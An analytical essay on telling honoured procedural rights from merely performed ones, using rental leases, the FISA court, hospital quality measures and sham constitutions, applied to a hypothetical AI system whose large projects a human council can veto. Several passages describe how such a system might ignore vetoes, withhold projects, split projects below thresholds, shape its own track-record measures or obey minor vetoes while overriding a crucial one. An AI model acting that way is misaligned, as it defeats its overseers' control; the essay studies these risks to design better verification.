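# How to tell whether procedural rights are honoured or only performed

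## Procedural rights, outcome guarantees and compliance in form only

A procedural right entitles someone to take part in a decision or to block it, whatever the result. Examples include the legal rights to a hearing, to a fair trial and to testify, as well as votes and vetoes. An outcome guarantee is a promise that some state of the world will hold, whoever decides and however they decide. When a much stronger party grants either one, the weaker party has to work out whether the stronger party is keeping its word. This can be hard with a procedural right, because the stronger party can follow every step of the procedure and still do what it would have done anyway.

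Suppose the lease for a block of rented flats lets the tenants' association reject any renovation that would raise the rent, and commits the landlord to keeping every flat at 18 degrees in winter. The power to reject renovations is a procedural right. The heating promise is an outcome guarantee. The tenants have no say in how the landlord meets it, and he breaks it if the flats are cold, even if he consulted them about the heating. The tenants are the holder of the procedural right, and the landlord, who promised to respect it, is the bound party. If the association rejects a new lobby and the landlord gives it up, though he wanted it and would have profited from it, he has honoured the right. If he holds the meeting, records the objections, counts the votes and then builds the lobby anyway as "repairs", he has only performed it, because the tenants' decision changed nothing he cared about.

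In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) made much the same distinction in US federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods in the 1960s, separating the "empty ritual" of participation from real power to affect the result. In New Haven, officials drafted a grant proposal without the residents, then called a large public meeting and took a show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic. The meeting did not change the plan. In Denver, planners had assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their pay cheques, and the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead. Still, the Denver planners gave up little that they wanted, and a right counts as honoured only if it also holds when compliance goes against the interests of the party bound by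 it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a say in a decision is worth having apart from the results it produces. Instrumentalists think it is not, as Reeves (2025) explains in *Agents of Our Interests*. Larry Alexander, an instrumentalist, holds that procedural rights would be unnecessary if an infallible God made official decisions. Christopher Wellman imagines a society that cannot find a thief, holds a lottery to choose someone to punish, and by a one-in-ten-million chance picks the actual thief. Wellman holds that the thief has no complaint. Reeves replies that people who have rights are also entitled to ensure that others respect them, and that this includes reasonable means of checking. For example, a customer whose money transfer never arrived may demand the documents, and the company owes answers to questions about them. The law article *Procedural Justice* also treats notice and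 an opportunity to be heard as a minimum of fairness, for reasons that go beyond accuracy and cost.

If the instrumentalists are right, a reliably kept guarantee of good results would make a veto redundant. On Reeves's view, people who traded their veto for such a guarantee would lose something even if the results never disappointed them. By his argument, the holder is also entitled to evidence of compliance, at least once there is reasonable doubt, but it doesn't settle what evidence would be enough when the bound party is far stronger.

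### A council with a veto over an AI system

Proposals for agreements between people and highly capable AI systems raise that problem in an extreme form. In the example used for most of this discussion, an AI system far more capable than people plans large projects such as dams, ports and power grids. Under an agreement, it must submit every project above a set size to a human council, which has 30 days to veto it. If the council does not veto the project in that time, the system may build it. The council is the holder and the AI system is the bound party.

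Part of the worry behind such a veto is that the projects might leave some people worse off. An outcome guarantee that no region's living standards will fall could address that worry directly. But the system can keep either commitment while breaking the other. If the council approves a port that ruins a fishing coast, the system has respected the veto but broken the guarantee. It could also violate the right and still keep the guarantee, by building a dam that the council vetoed but that leaves every region richer.

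The veto and the guarantee also require different evidence. To check the veto, an inspector needs to know when the system submitted the dam proposal, whether the council objected in time, and whether anyone poured concrete afterwards. To check the guarantee, someone has to choose a measure of living standards, draw the regions and fix a starting year, and the parties may still disagree about how to treat a fall that followed a drought.

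Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, analyses a similar hypothetical arrangement, in which a superintelligent system has a limited public role and human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it. He distinguishes bounded gaps in capability from radical ones. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than legislators do, but the gap is bounded because legislators with staff economists can see whether inflation is on target and can replace the bank's leadership. A gap becomes radical when the overseers can no longer evaluate the agent's performance for themselves. The council could be on either side of that point, and much of what follows depends on which.

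### A year without a veto

Suppose the agreement has been in force for a year. The AI system has submitted forty projects, all of them on time, and the council has vetoed none. A veto log, meaning a record of proposals submitted, vetoes cast and what the bound party did afterwards, would have forty entries and an empty column for vetoes. At least four situations would produce it:

- The council examined all forty projects and agreed with them.
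- The AI system foresaw which projects the council would refuse, and did not submit them.
- The council could not judge what it saw, and so had no basis for refusing anything.
- The AI system would have ignored a veto, and the occasion never arose.

More than one of these situations can hold at once. A council may sincerely approve of every project and still have no real veto, because the system would have overridden any objection. Not all of these situations reflect badly on the arrangement. If the system holds back a project because it expects the council to refuse, which political scientists call an anticipated reaction, the council has influence that a log of vetoes would not record.

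A real example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a US court that rules on government requests to conduct wiretaps or searches for foreign intelligence under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. According to a Department of Justice report to Congress (2026), the government filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance in 2025, and the court approved them all, changing the proposed orders in eight. Those figures alone would make the court look like a rubber stamp, a body whose approval the government needs but which never withholds it on its own judgement, but the same report also counts the draft applications that the government must normally submit at least a week earlier. Of 257 drafts for surveillance or physical search, the court granted 157, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The court therefore modified or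 denied, in part or in full, 100 of the 257 drafts (39%), and hardly any of this shows in the count of final applications.

Walton (2013), in *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*, described to the Senate how the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews applications. He was then the court's presiding judge, and press reports were citing an approval rate above 99%. A staff lawyer reviews the draft application and writes up its weaknesses, the judge forms a preliminary view, and the staff pass that view to the government. The government can then add information, amend the application, ask for a hearing or decide not to file. Over three months in 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted. *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, an article in the Stanford Law Review, suggests that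 this early feedback may be an especially important cause of the near-perfect success rate.

These figures show that a court can push back often even when it approves every application. They are weaker evidence that the pushback mattered, because they come from the court and the government, the two institutions whose relationship is in question. Walton also conceded that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be a "judgment call". The government may have lost nothing it valued when an order was modified. High approval rates are also common. Walton pointed out that only five of 13,593 applications for criminal wiretaps between 2008 and 2012 were not authorised. Applicants who know the legal standard may file requests that meet it, in which case the approvals would reflect agreement.

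Applying the court's case to the council raises a further difficulty. The government learns of the judges' reluctance through conversations about a draft, so someone can count the drafts. A much more capable AI system might predict the council's refusal without any exchange. The project would then never be written down, and an auditor would have nothing to count.

The same court also approved applications that its judges could not properly assess, and a count of approvals would not distinguish these from any others. In October 2016 and in January, April and June 2017, four different judges approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The Washington Examiner reported that the Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 "significant errors and omissions" in connection with the applications. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's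 *Misc. 19-02 Order* (2019) records that the government disclosed some misstatements in July 2018, but that the court learned of most of those discussed in the order only on 9 December 2019, more than two years after the last approval.

The judges had the training to assess the applications but lacked the facts. Arnstein describes a neighbourhood council that lacked both the facts and expert help. Its members signed a proposal for a new services centre without learning that it would only refer residents to the same waiting lines across town, and they had no technical advisers to explain the fine print. More disclosure would have solved the judges' problem, and disclosure together with advisers might have solved the council's. Even both might not be enough for a council facing a far more capable AI system. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot inspect because they lack the tools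 from reasoning they could not follow even with full access, and only the first is an engineering problem.

The nearest parallel to a veto that the bound party would ignore is surveillance for which the government never asked permission. Aftergood (2009), in *Interim IG Report on Surveillance Program Released*, notes that the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance programme ran from 2001 to 2007 outside the FISA legal framework that normally governs such work. The parallel is imperfect, since bypassing a court is different from defying its order. But a count of approved applications cannot include surveillance that went ahead without one. Similarly, if an AI system built large projects without submitting them to the council, the council's log would contain no record of them.

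### The views in dispute and the questions between them

The dispute is about which further evidence would separate these situations. On one view, procedural terms are easier to verify than outcome guarantees, because it is easier to observe whether a project stopped after a veto than whether a whole region's living standards held up. Sceptics answer that texts and forms prove little, and they point to sham constitutions, which Law and Versteeg (2014), in *Constitutional Variation among Strains of Authoritarianism*, compare to Potemkin villages. Scholars of legislatures under dictatorship point to the opposite error. Formal approval can hide real influence, because a ruler may shape his proposals to suit an assembly that never votes one down. On the most austere view, only the balance of power matters, so a right lasts as long as its holder can impose serious consequences for a breach. Arnstein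 comes close to this view when she calls participation without a redistribution of power empty, as does Rost when he calls a formal override "insufficient" without the practical capacity to use it.

Much of the disagreement is about four questions of evidence. People on different sides may agree that a log with no vetoes is ambiguous but disagree about what a fuller log could show, such as one that also records drafts, withdrawals and rejected projects that were resubmitted under another name.

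They also differ about causal tests, which compare what happens when the holder decides one way with what happens when it decides the other. Even when an actual objection is followed by a retreat, the cause can be uncertain. In 2012 twelve national parliaments in the European Union objected to a draft regulation on the right to collective action, enough to trigger a "yellow card" that obliged the European Commission to review it. The Commission withdrew the draft but denied that the objections were the reason, saying that the proposal lacked political support in the Council, where the member states' governments sit. A log would have recorded a victory for the parliaments, but Rost concludes that they succeeded only because political conditions independently favoured withdrawal.

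Whether approval counts when the holder cannot judge the proposal depends partly on the facts and partly on what a right is for. An instrumentalist might accept uninformed approval if the projects turned out well. On Reeves's account, the system owes the council an explanation it can examine and contest, and getting a signature without one does not meet that obligation.

Conduct under observation may not predict conduct that nobody observes, or conduct when the stakes are much higher. The AI system might honour a dozen vetoes of minor bridges that barely affected its goals, and the council would still have to decide how far to rely on that record before vetoing a project central to those goals. Rost adds that a sufficiently capable agent could anticipate and shape the measures by which people judge its track record.

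## The view that procedural terms are easier to verify than outcome terms

Supporters of procedural terms argue that inspectors can check them more easily than outcome terms. If lorries are pouring concrete at a dam site two months after the council vetoed the dam, an inspector can establish when and where the breach occurred and which party had the duty to stop, without needing a theory of the regional economy.

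The guarantee about living standards is much harder for her to verify, even once the parties have agreed on a measure and a starting year. Household surveys take months, and a dam may take a decade to affect the farms downstream. Sampling error can make steady incomes look like falling ones. If incomes did fall, a drought or a factory closure may be the cause. The cause wouldn't matter under a strict guarantee, like the landlord's heating promise, but few parties would accept unlimited responsibility for the weather. Once the guarantee has an exception for drought, a fall in incomes no longer proves a breach by itself. Steady or rising incomes don't show that the system protected anyone either, since a higher price for the local crop could have had the same effect.

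### How many cases an auditor needs

Suppose the bound party skips a required step on 5% of occasions, and an auditor checks 60 occasions picked at random. The chance that the party took the step on all 60 is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach.

Now suppose the agreement promises that the projects will not make long power cuts more common, and the share of people who suffer one rises from 10% to 12%. To detect the rise, the auditor compares people near the projects with similar people elsewhere. By the usual conventions, she accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people she needs in each group is roughly

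n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88] / (0.12 − 0.10)²

which comes to a little over 3,800. A common correction raises it to just over 3,900, so she needs about 7,800 people in all. The size of the difference enters as a square, and halving it would roughly quadruple the sample.

The gap depends on the numbers chosen. If long power cuts doubled from 10% to 20%, about 200 people per group would be enough to detect the change. If the bound party skipped the step only once in 200 occasions, the auditor would need to examine about 600 occasions for the same 95% chance of finding a breach, and the procedural term would be harder to check. Procedures still have one advantage whatever the numbers, because a single breach proves that a rule without exceptions was broken, while a single household without power doesn't show that long cuts have become more common, since one in ten had them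 before.

The audit calculation also assumes that breaches fall at random. A party that skipped the step only for the one decision in 1,000 it cared about most would have a 94% chance of escaping an audit of 60. The council could avoid this by checking all forty large projects each year. It would then need a complete list of projects, which the example of warrantless surveillance shows it might not have, and inspectors who can recognise a skipped step. If they notice only half of the skipped steps, the 95% chance of finding a breach in the first example falls to 78%.

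### Evidence from hospitals

A health service can judge a hospital by what its staff do for patients or by how many patients die, and health researchers have compared these two kinds of measure directly. Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, calculated how much data each measure would need for heart attacks. They took four treatments that trials had shown to prevent deaths: aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors. They estimated that 30% of heart attack patients would die in a hospital that used none of these treatments, and about 14% in one that used them in every suitable case.

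They then imagined two hospitals with 450 such patients a year each, serving identical populations and diagnosing heart attacks in the same way. One used none of the treatments. If the other used them at 31% of the full rate, its death rate would be 25% instead of 30%, saving 22 lives a year. Detecting that difference would take about three years of data on deaths, but treatment records for only 27 patients from each hospital. Detecting a difference of one percentage point in the death rate would take 73 years of data on deaths, or four months of treatment records.

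These calculations are about fictional hospitals. Most of the assumptions favour the outcome measure, since real hospitals treat different mixes of patients and the estimate of lives saved was generous. But assuming that the first hospital used none of the treatments favours the process measure, because even a little use stands out against a baseline of zero. If the first hospital had used them at half the full rate and the other at 56%, the death rates would still differ by one point. By the standard formula, detecting the difference in treatment would then take about 1,000 patients' records per hospital, or a little over two years, while detecting the difference in deaths would take nearly sixty years. The advantage of process measures would be much smaller, but still large.

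Outcomes are hard to interpret for reasons besides chance. Davies and Crombie (1995), in *Assessing the quality of care*, an editorial on the same calculations, point out that a death rate of 25% means little until it is compared with rates at other hospitals or in earlier years, and differences between the patients complicate the comparison. By contrast, if only 30% of eligible patients receive clot-dissolving drugs within six hours, both the failing and the remedy are obvious. Some outcomes also take years to measure. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care*, which describes the choice of measures in Japan, notes that the usual outcome in cancer care is survival after five years. It is also easier to assign responsibility for a process. *Performance management of generalist care for hospitalised multimorbid patients*, a review of how hospitals assess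 general physicians, suggests that process measures can capture an individual doctor's work, whereas outcomes depend more on the whole team.

The link between good process and good results is less certain. The systematic review *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?* found 36 relevant studies, and studies with the same design reached conflicting conclusions. Hospitals that followed recommended care more closely had lower death rates in one study but not in another. This is a reason to distrust death rates as a guide to care, but equally a reason to doubt that a hospital that follows the recommended steps will have more survivors. Mant and Hicks themselves thought it inappropriate to monitor a process without evidence that it leads to better outcomes.

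Whether that condition applies to the council depends on why people want the veto. If they want it to protect living standards, they need evidence that vetoes do this, and they have nothing like the drug trials. If they agree with Reeves that they are owed more than good results, the veto is itself part of what the system promised. The system's record of stopping after vetoes is then direct evidence of whether it keeps that promise, whatever happens to living standards.

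### Indicators and legal obligations

Human rights monitors use both kinds of evidence. OHCHR's *Human Rights Indicators* (2012), a guide from the UN human rights office, divides measures into structural, process and outcome indicators. Structural indicators cover a state's formal commitments, such as treaties, laws and institutions. Process indicators track what it does to meet them, and outcome indicators track how far people enjoy the right. For the right not to be tortured, the guide's examples are, in that order, the date on which a code of conduct for interrogations came into force, the proportion of custodial staff formally investigated for abuse, and the number of reported cases of torture.

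For the council, a written veto would be a structural indicator, the proportion of vetoes after which work stopped would be a process indicator, and regional living standards would be an outcome indicator. The UN guide supports the claim that process indicators respond faster. It describes outcomes as slow-moving because they combine the effects of many processes. Life expectancy, for example, depends on vaccination, nutrition and violence. Studies of constitutional compliance, covered in the next section, measure how far a state's conduct falls short of its text.

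But OHCHR also asks for at least one outcome indicator for each main element of a right, and for process indicators with a plausible link to that outcome. It prefers to measure a process by the tangible improvement it produces instead of the money spent on it, since regions that spend more do not always get better results. On that principle, the council should count the projects that its objections stopped or changed, and give little weight to the number of meetings. OHCHR also acknowledges that the categories overlap. For example, the share of people with health insurance is a process indicator for the right to health and an outcome indicator for the right to social security.

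International law has a distinction that looks similar, between obligations of conduct, which require effort, and obligations of result, which require a particular outcome. The International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies international law, comments that the distinction may help establish when a breach has occurred. The International Court of Justice (2025) relied on it in an advisory opinion on climate change. A state that takes every measure at its disposal has met an obligation of conduct even if it misses the objective, but it breaches an obligation of result if the required outcome doesn't come about.

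The distinction between procedural and outcome terms does not match the court's distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result. Under the Paris Agreement, each state must prepare and communicate a national climate plan. The court classes this procedural step as an obligation of result, and achieving the plan's targets as an obligation of conduct. *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* explains that the state must make its best efforts to meet the targets but does not have to guarantee success. An official can quickly confirm that a state has filed its plan, but judging whether it made its best efforts means working out what else it could have done.

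Procedural terms can be especially hard to verify when the bound party is more capable than its overseers. If the AI system promised to make every effort to avoid harm, the council would have to know which options the system had passed over to tell whether it had kept that promise. This could be harder than verifying living standards, which people can at least measure without understanding the system's reasoning.

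A dated event also does not always settle whether a state has complied. The UN climate convention of 1992 requires certain states to adopt national policies to limit emissions. The International Court of Justice treats this as an obligation of result, but holds that adopting a policy "as a mere formality" is not enough, because the policy must be able to achieve the goal. A verifier can easily check when a policy was adopted, but must also judge whether it could work, which is the kind of causal question that procedural terms seemed to avoid.

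### Checking before and after the fact

Most of the checks so far detect a breach after it has happened, as when the inspector finds concrete in the valley or the auditor finds a missing form. Such evidence helps only if someone can still act on it, and once a reservoir has covered a village, little can be done except compensate the villagers. Other checks examine, in advance, the arrangement that should prevent the breach. For instance, the council might hold one of two keys to the account that pays for construction. Engineers could then test, before the system submits anything, whether a payment fails when the council withholds its key.

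Procedural terms are easier to verify because they set an order of events. Submission and the 30-day wait must come before construction, so a lock can block construction until both are complete. A lock can't keep a region's living standards from falling. The closest equivalent is a deposit that pays out if they fall. People can inspect the deposit in advance, but it secures only the compensation.

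Even if the lock passes its test, people must still take a good deal on trust. The system might have other money, or be able to build without paying anyone through that account, and engineers less capable than the system might overlook a flaw in the lock. Without a lock, the veto loses much of its advantage in timing, because people can confirm in advance only that the agreement contains a veto and that the council can cast one. They learn whether the system will stop only when the council vetoes something the system would otherwise do, though this would still usually be sooner than they would learn of a fall in living standards.

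### Contracts that cannot list every result

Economists have a separate argument for procedural terms, which applies even if outcomes are easy to measure. They call a contract incomplete when the parties cannot describe in advance every situation it will have to cover. In the theory that Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed in the 1980s, such a contract can still settle who decides when something unforeseen happens. A town that leases out its harbour for fifty years cannot list every future use of the quay, but it can keep the right to refuse new ones.

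A list of forbidden results covers only the harms that its drafters thought to name. This problem would be severe in an agreement with a far more capable AI system, which may come up with projects that the drafters could not have described. A veto can also cover harms that nobody named, provided the council can recognise them in a proposal.

The argument shows why the parties might need procedural terms, but not that they can verify compliance. The town can go to court if the tenant ignores a refusal, but the council may have no comparable recourse. Procedural terms are also incomplete. A term covering "every project above a set size" needs a definition of size, and the system could split one large project into several small ones, a workaround that a later section discusses.

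*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991) reaches a related conclusion from the difficulty of measurement alone. When an employee has several tasks and the employer can't easily assess performance, restrictions on what the employee may do can take the place of rewards for results. The model implies that a salesperson on commission should have more freedom to do personal business in working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to focus on the job. By the same reasoning, people who can't measure whether an AI system's projects serve them have more reason to restrict which projects it may build.

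### When the measured term displaces the unmeasured one

The main objection to relying on what is easy to verify comes from the same model. The employee chooses how much effort to put into each task. Let t stand for these efforts, C(t) for what they cost the employee, and x = μ(t) + ε for what the employer observes, where ε is random error. If pay consists of a fixed sum β plus a reward at rates α for what the employer observes, the job is worth

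αᵀμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

to the employee. Here r is the employee's dislike of risk and Σ describes the size of the errors, so the last term is the cost of having one's pay depend partly on luck. Suppose that C depends only on total effort, so that an hour costs the same whichever task it goes to. Effort on a task that the employer cannot observe then adds to the cost and nothing to the pay. If the employer raises the reward for an observed task, the employee moves effort towards it and away from the others.

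Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure some of the work well. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for the tasks that compete with it. They illustrate this with proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected to draw teachers away from encouraging curiosity and teaching pupils to write. Rewarding a measured task can also lead people to cheat on it. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught after giving her geography pupils answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

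If people renewed the agreement with the AI system each year because of a clean procedural record, the system would have a reason to submit projects on time and fill in every form. Auditors would find it much harder to score whether the documents helped the council understand a dam. The parallel with teachers is imperfect, since in the model effort on one task takes effort away from another, and a highly capable system might produce punctual and clear submissions with almost no extra effort. But clear submissions might also lead to more vetoes of projects that the system wanted, and the auditors would give it credit only for being punctual.

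One reply is to keep the procedural terms and add a few outcome floors, which are minimum conditions that must hold even if the records show that every procedure was followed. For example, a floor might require that no town go more than two days without drinking water, as measured by someone other than the AI system. If a town's supply failed for longer, the system would have to suspend new projects until the council had investigated, even if nobody had proved that the system was to blame. The drawback is that it would occasionally have to suspend new projects after an accident it did not cause.

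Floors work best against large harms, which can be detected in smaller samples. A doubling of long power cuts shows up in groups of 200 people, but a rise from 10% to 12% needs groups of nearly 4,000. Floors do less against a system that keeps every reading just above the minimum while causing harm that nobody measures. Adding more floors would catch some of this harm, but each one brings back the problem of deciding in advance which results matter. A floor may also detect an irreversible harm too late.

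### Outcomes that are as easy to observe as a procedure

Some outcome terms are much easier to check than living standards. A tenant can check the landlord's promise of 18 degrees with just a thermometer. The Kyoto Protocol set binding emission limits for 37 states and the European Union, requiring an average cut of 5% from 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The International Court of Justice considers that these limits can still be used to assess whether a state complied, and that missing one may be an internationally wrongful act. The limits were practical to check partly because each state could count and influence its own emissions. If the protocol had limited global temperature instead, the states would have been left arguing over who had caused any excess.

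The terms below differ in how soon a breach would show. Some are from the council's agreement, and others are ones its drafters might add.

| Term | Kind | What an inspector looks for | When a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No construction during the 30-day wait | Procedural | Work on the site before the wait ends | Within days, if someone watches the site |
| Serious consideration of the council's objections | Procedural | Reasons given, and changes to the plan | Possibly never |
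| A named valley stays unflooded | Outcome | Water in the valley | Within days |
| Emissions stay below a fixed limit for five years | Outcome | Emission inventories | Usually after the five years |
| No region's living standards fall | Outcome | Household surveys, and an agreed way to treat droughts | After months or years, with room for dispute |

A term protecting a named valley is as easy to check as a waiting period because an inspector can see whether the condition holds, without a sample or a comparison group. Serious consideration is also procedural, but it is hard to check because it depends on the bound party's internal deliberation. Supporters of procedural terms are therefore right about steps that leave a visible trace, but wrong if they extend the claim to every term about how a decision should be made. Drafters could protect many valleys by name and check each one easily, but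 they would still need some say over projects that threaten a place or way of life nobody thought to list.

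## The view that written rights prove little: evidence from sham constitutions

An AI system gives up nothing by writing a veto into an agreement if it expects to ignore the veto. Sceptics of written rights point to national constitutions, many of which promise liberties that the government denies. Under a sham constitution, people's rights on paper (de jure) differ widely from their rights in practice (de facto).

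The political scientist Karl Loewenstein proposed the best-known classification of constitutions in 1957. In a normative constitution, the rules govern how officials actually use their power. A nominal constitution is valid law, but social and economic conditions do not yet allow officials to follow it. A semantic constitution merely records the existing distribution of power for the benefit of those who hold it. Loewenstein compared the normative constitution to a suit that fits and is worn, the nominal one to a suit that hangs in the wardrobe until its owner grows into it, and the semantic one to fancy dress. In 1962 Giovanni Sartori described the façade constitution, which looks like a real guarantee of liberty but which the rulers disregard. He distinguished it from a text that openly sets out unlimited power, which protects nobody but does not mislead.

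A nominal constitution and a façade can leave the same record of broken promises. ConstitutionNet's *Constitutions…in Dictatorships?* gives two examples of empty promises. North Korea's constitution guarantees free speech, and Niger's guaranteed health and education when the country ranked last of 182 on the Human Development Index. But Niger's government may have lacked the money for clinics and schools, while North Korea's could stop punishing critics without spending anything. Honouring a veto is like allowing free speech in this respect, because the AI system needs no resources to leave a dam unbuilt. If it built the dam after a veto, it could not blame a lack of resources.

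### Why governments write promises they mean to break

Law and Versteeg give two reasons why an authoritarian government might adopt a sham constitution. A government that does not even profess support for human rights and democracy risks being shunned by other countries. Professing it also carries little risk, because no institution at home or abroad can force the government to comply.

Some authoritarian governments instead have constitutions that openly restrict rights. Saudi Arabia's requires the media to use "courteous language" and obey state regulation, and the first Soviet constitution committed the state to depriving people of rights that they used against the socialist revolution. Law and Versteeg note that empty promises can harm a regime, and that an accurate constitution can help its members coordinate.

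The same reasoning applies to the council's agreement. If people would reject any agreement without a veto, a system would sign one with a veto whether it meant to respect the veto or ignore it. The council could then learn nothing about the system's intentions from its signature unless signing put an insincere system at a disadvantage, for example by giving the council control of equipment that the system could not easily replace.

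### Scoring a constitution by its broken promises

Law and Versteeg (2013) set out to measure how common sham constitutions are. According to *The comparative constitutional compliance database* (Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, 2023), they read 729 constitutions that 188 countries had adopted between 1946 and 2010, and recorded which of 15 rights each one contained. The rights included freedom from torture, a fair trial, the vote, freedom of religion, health, education and equality at work. Law and Versteeg then rated how well each country protected each right in practice, relying mainly on a database of human rights conditions from 1981 to 2010.

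For each right i, let p be 1 if the constitution promises it and 0 if it does not, and let d be the level of actual protection, from 0 for none to 1 for full protection. The country's score for a year is

Σ pᵢdᵢ / Σ pᵢ

or the total protection of the promised rights divided by the number of rights promised. A country that promises all 15 rights and fully protects six, with no protection for the rest, scores 6/15, or 0.40. A country that promises four and protects three scores 3/4, or 0.75.

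Suppose the second country protects none of the 11 rights that it left out of its constitution. Its citizens then enjoy half as many of the 15 rights as the first country's citizens do, yet its score is much higher. This is because Law and Versteeg wanted to measure whether governments kept their word, not how well they treated people. The first country could raise its score from 0.40 to a perfect 1.00 by deleting the nine broken promises from its constitution, even if nothing changed for its citizens.

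In *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (2012), an I-CONnect blog post on the first version of the study, Law responded to Busingye Kabumba, a lecturer in constitutional law in Kampala, who had called Uganda's 1995 constitution "an elaborate farce" that served to keep the president in power. Law named Sudan as the worst offender, followed closely by Zimbabwe. Uganda did not make his and Versteeg's list of the 25 worst. He acknowledged that countries that promise little do not score badly, however they behave. Part of Kabumba's complaint concerned the president's hold on office, which the study's list of 15 rights captures poorly. None of those rights would reflect the Ugandan parliament's removal of the two-term presidential limit in 2005.

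Protection in practice was also hard to measure. Gutmann and colleagues point out that Law and Versteeg had to combine five sources of data, and used life expectancy and literacy to judge whether a state honoured the rights to health and education. Gutmann and colleagues consider these proxies crude. People in a poor country may die young even if their government does everything it can, so a low score on these rights may reflect a nominal constitution rather than a façade.

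Other ways of calculating the gap can hide broken promises. Law and Versteeg separately scored rights that a government respects without having promised them. A later study of post-socialist countries by Metelska-Szaniawska combined these with broken promises in one score. It subtracted each country's total for rights protected from its total for rights promised, then divided by seven, the number of rights studied. In that calculation, allowing free movement without having promised it can cancel out torturing prisoners despite a written ban. Similarly, an AI system's score could hide an ignored veto if the system consulted the council about a small bridge that the agreement does not cover.

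### A second measure and the trouble with expert ratings

Gutmann and colleagues built a larger database to address some of these problems. It covers 175 countries from 1900 to 2020 and 14 rules in four groups:

- Property and the rule of law: private property, judicial independence, equality before the law, and the rule of law.
- Political rights: freedom of association, freedom of assembly, and the right to form parties.
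- Civil rights: free media, free speech, free movement, and freedom of religion.
- Basic human rights: the right to life, freedom from slavery, and protection from torture.

All the data on constitutional texts come from one research project, and all the data on practice come from another, Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem). A country scores 1 for a rule it promises and keeps, 0 for one it promises and breaks, and 0.5 for one it doesn't promise. A country can therefore score above or below 0.5 only by making a promise.

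The table compares the two scoring methods for invented countries. It uses simple averages, whereas the database gives more weight to the rules that are most representative of their group and puts the results on a different scale.

| Invented country | Rules promised, of 14 | Rules kept | Share of promises kept | Average with 0.5 for rules not promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises one rule and keeps it | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
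| Promises five and keeps them all | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Promises everything and keeps six | 14 | 6 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| The same country after deleting the eight broken promises | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Under the newer method, a country that keeps five promises scores higher than one that keeps a single promise. A government can still raise its score by deleting the promises it breaks, but by less than under the older method. The choice of method makes little difference to most countries' scores. When Gutmann and colleagues applied both methods to their data, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean that one set perfectly predicts the other.

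Gutmann and colleagues found a weaker correlation, 0.67, with a third measure, V-Dem's expert ratings of how far members of each country's government respect the constitution. They call this rating a "black box" because nobody knows what each expert understands by respecting the constitution. One might rely on her own reading of the text, while another might count only the violations that a national court has confirmed. Some experts rated compliance in places that had no constitution of their own, such as Algeria before independence in 1962. The experts also rate China above the United States in recent years, which Gutmann and colleagues find difficult to justify.

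Their own database also relies on V-Dem's experts for what happens in practice, but it uses their answers to narrower questions, such as whether the authorities allow peaceful assemblies. Two experts are more likely to mean the same thing by an assembly than by respect for a constitution. For the same reason, the council would do better to ask an inspector whether work on the dam stopped within a week of the veto than whether the AI system respects the council.

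The threshold for compliance is more troubling. Most of V-Dem's questions have five possible answers, and Gutmann and colleagues count either of the top two as compliance. So a government counts as complying with freedom of assembly even if it arbitrarily refuses permission "in rare cases". They reason that such lapses are not intentional or systematic disregard. But a government might allow a hundred harmless marches and refuse only the one that could bring it down. If an AI system obeyed 19 vetoes and overrode the twentieth because it was the only one that mattered to its plans, it could still count as compliant under a similar threshold.

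None of these scores shows whether a government complied when it had a reason not to. A government with no wish to censor newspapers gets the same press freedom score as one that tolerates damaging stories every week, although only the second has shown that it honours the right against its own interests. The scores are better for identifying broken promises than for explaining why a government kept the others.

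### Terms that threaten a sanction

Gutmann and colleagues also examined whether particular clauses are associated with better compliance. In a quarter of their observations, the constitution allowed the head of state or government to be dismissed for violating it. Compliance was about 0.47 standard deviations higher where this clause was in force (95% confidence interval roughly 0.16 to 0.77). In 81% of observations, the constitution required office holders to swear an oath to uphold it. The difference associated with the oath was only 0.07 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain.

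These estimates account for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes in a given year, but the dismissal clause may still not be the cause. A country that overthrows a dictator may adopt such a clause and stop torturing prisoners in the same year, for the same reason. The oath may also have some effect that is hard to detect in such noisy data, since its confidence interval extends to about 0.35.

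The difference is still what we would expect if sanctions matter more than declarations. An oath repeats the promise, while a dismissal clause gives somebody a reason and a procedure to act when a leader breaks it. The equivalent in the council's agreement would be a term letting the council shut down the system's construction work for a year if the system ignores a veto. The council would also need the means to carry out that term, since it too is only text.

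### How much of this evidence concerns procedures

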